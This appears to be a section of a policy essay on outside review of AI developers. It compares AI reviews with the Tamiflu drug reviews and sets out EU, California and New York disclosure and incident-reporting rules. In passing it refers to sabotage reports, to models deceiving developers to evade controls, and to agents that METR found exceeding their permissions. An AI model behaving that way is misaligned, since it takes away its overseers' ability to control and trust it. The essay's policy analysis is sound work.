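The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for data in 2009 and published their analysis of the full reports in 2014. If a review of an AI model took as long, hardly anyone would still be using the model when the review came out. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5 between spring 2025 and September 2026.

Most of the delay over Tamiflu came from Roche's refusals to share its files rather than from the time needed to read them. The EMA delivered its own files within 17 weeks. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR reviewed the company's February 2026 sabotage report by March, but the public had already been using the model for weeks, so the review came too late to inform its release.

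A late review can still be useful, because companies reuse their methods. Some of Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for almost a year, and it released several models in that time. An outsider who found such a fault in the records of an old model would also have helped protect the users of the next one. Reviewers can also examine a company's procedures rather than each model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends regular outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks, which is often unclear.

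Open-weight models are the exception, because a review that comes after release may be too late. Their developers let anyone download the numbers that make the model work. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after a bad review, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Reviewers who need an invitation

IQWiG could threaten insurance coverage of Pfizer's drug, and the Tamiflu reviewers could ask the EMA for the documents Roche refused to send. An AI developer that dislikes a review can usually decline to take part in the next one. Stelling and colleagues checked all 12 frameworks for a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and every company scored 0%.

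Anthropic could have vetoed METR's critical review of its staff survey and did not, so the absence of a promise does not show that companies suppress reports. But METR had to rely on Anthropic's restraint, and readers have no way to know about a review that a company did veto. Other commitments to outside scrutiny are also limited. Anthropic promised a roughly annual third-party review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had run its staff survey on schedule without noticing that the lowest possible answer was "under 50%".

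Relying on invitations also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. Most of the published criticism concerns Anthropic, largely because it has shown reviewers more than other companies have. A company that invites nobody avoids such criticism, much as the drug makers that ignored the Drug Effectiveness Review Project did.

The pool of experts is also small, and people move between reviewing companies and working for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to verify what AI developers tell it. By the time it appeared, one member of its writing group had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Both moves were disclosed, and experience inside a company can make someone a better reviewer. But a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without taking its money.

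### What developers must disclose by law

Legal duties could make outside scrutiny less dependent on goodwill. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

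| | EU code of practice | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | As in California |
| For the authorities | The framework, and a report on each model before its release | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months | As in California |
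| Serious incidents | Within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Changes to the framework | To the authorities within 5 business days, with a changelog | Public within 30 days, with a justification | As in California |

The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, receives the most information. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that each model report must describe how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires independent outsiders to test models, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's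 *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

These powers will matter only if officials use them, as the EMA failed to do with Tamiflu.

The American laws rely more on publication. In AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. These duties concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A developer that breaks the law or its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as violating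 a framework.

California lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or the public. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Requiring developers to keep records is useful, but this requirement covers only the text redacted from published documents, not the test transcripts behind them.

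The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the cases in which METR found agents exceeding their permissions would probably not qualify.

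In California, the public cannot use freedom of information law to obtain incident reports or the summaries on internal models. New York's law has the same restriction (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). California must publish anonymised totals of incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Even if a state released the summaries, readers would get another account written by the company. The EMA, by contrast, had thousands of pages of trial reports to release when it opened its files in 2010.

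The European and American rules on revising frameworks may not solve the problem that Zhu found, because a company can explain in general terms why it changed a framework without listing every promise it weakened. In Zhu's small sample, the share of changes without a clear announcement was 60% before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy would show every edit, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for its largest.

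New York's attorney general announced a special unit on 17 November to enforce the state's RAISE Act, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues also support California's approach but say the state needs better ways to check what companies tell it.

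New California laws create what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). The laws set up a system for certifying auditors, but de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the state has until 1 January 2029 to have the full registry running. In the meantime, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far the assessors were involved with each new model, but it sets no minimum level of involvement and gives assessors no right to see the evidence.
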